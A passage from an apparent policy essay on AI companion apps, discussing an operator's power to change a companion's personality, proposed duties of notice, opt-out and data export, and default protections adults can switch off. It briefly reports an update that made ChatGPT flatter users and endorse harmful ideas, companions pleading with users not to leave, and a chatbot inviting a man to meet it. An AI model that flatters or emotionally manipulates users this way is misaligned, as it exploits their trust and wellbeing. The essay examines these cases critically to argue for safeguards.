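Lange argues that the operator holds an unusual kind of power. If a friend becomes cold, you can ask why, and the friend has to answer for it. When an update makes a companion cold, the character can't answer for the change, and the company that decided on it isn't part of the conversation. Lange therefore considers it wrong, unless something outweighs the wrong, to design a product that invites the expectations of friendship while the company keeps this power.

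Lange argues that a disclaimer doesn't cancel expectations that the company deliberately creates through memory, affection and lines such as "I'll always be here for you," even if users know they are buying a product and have accepted terms that allow changes. This seems right about the marketing, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep every character unchanged, because a companion that can never change can't be made safer.

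Lange proposes advance notice of changes to a companion's personality, a period in which users can opt out, portable records and help with the transition when a service ends. Neither New York's 2025 law nor SB 243 requires any of these. The duties would have to vary with the reason for the change:

| Event | Possible duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change of personality | Notice, with the old version available for a limited time | Running two versions costs more |
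| Urgent safety fix | Immediate change, with an explanation soon afterwards | Operators may call ordinary changes urgent |
| Planned closure | Notice, an export and a refund for unused time | Some users will be distressed anyway |
| Bankruptcy | An export tool that users already have | Nobody may be left to run the service |

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse harmful ideas, and the company reversed it within days. A 30-day notice period might have given users time to object to the update, but without an exception for urgent fixes, it would also have delayed the reversal.

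An export needs to include more than the old chats. The operator could also give the user the character's written instructions and saved notes as text files, which another app could load. The new companion would have the user's name and history, but it might still sound different because it would run on another model. The export would put years of intimate conversation in one file, so the operator should confirm the user's identity before releasing it.

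The case for advance notice and an export rests on users' accounts and ethical argument. No trial appears to have tested whether either measure reduces grief. A few weeks' warning would at least let people say goodbye or save what they want to keep, and would cost a solvent company little.

### Defaults that adults can switch off

Legislators could give adults some of the protections children get, but let them switch these off. By default, a companion might send no push notifications, suggest a pause after an hour and let users say goodbye without pleading with them to stay. A user who wanted a clingier character could change the settings.

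The main advantage of a default that applies to everyone is that nobody has to identify lonely adults or single them out. Eom and colleagues interviewed a ChatGPT user who felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling" when the system changed its tone and displayed a blue badge. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth made parting sadder but did not measurably harm adults' emotional health. This supports limiting pleas but not banning warmth.

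Operators already choose the default settings for the many people who never change them, and some turn notifications on because it brings users back. Critics could call it paternalistic for the state to set even a default, but the more serious objection is that some people would lose a benefit. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a 63-year-old woman who exercises more, remembers her ten medications and has met new people since she installed an ElliQ. She might have benefited much less if the robot had stayed silent until she spoke to it.

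Instead of setting a default for features like this, the operator could ask each new user to choose. The choices might be to let the app or robot start conversations every day, only at certain hours or never, with no reward for any answer. The question should come from the settings screen and not from the character, because a user may find it hard to refuse a companion that says it would love to write first.

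Adults should not be able to turn off some protections. They gain nothing from a false testimonial or a hidden charge, and someone in a crisis should still be told about a helpline. A man who believes that a chatbot is waiting for him in an apartment also cannot judge whether to turn off the rule that stops the chatbot from inviting him there.
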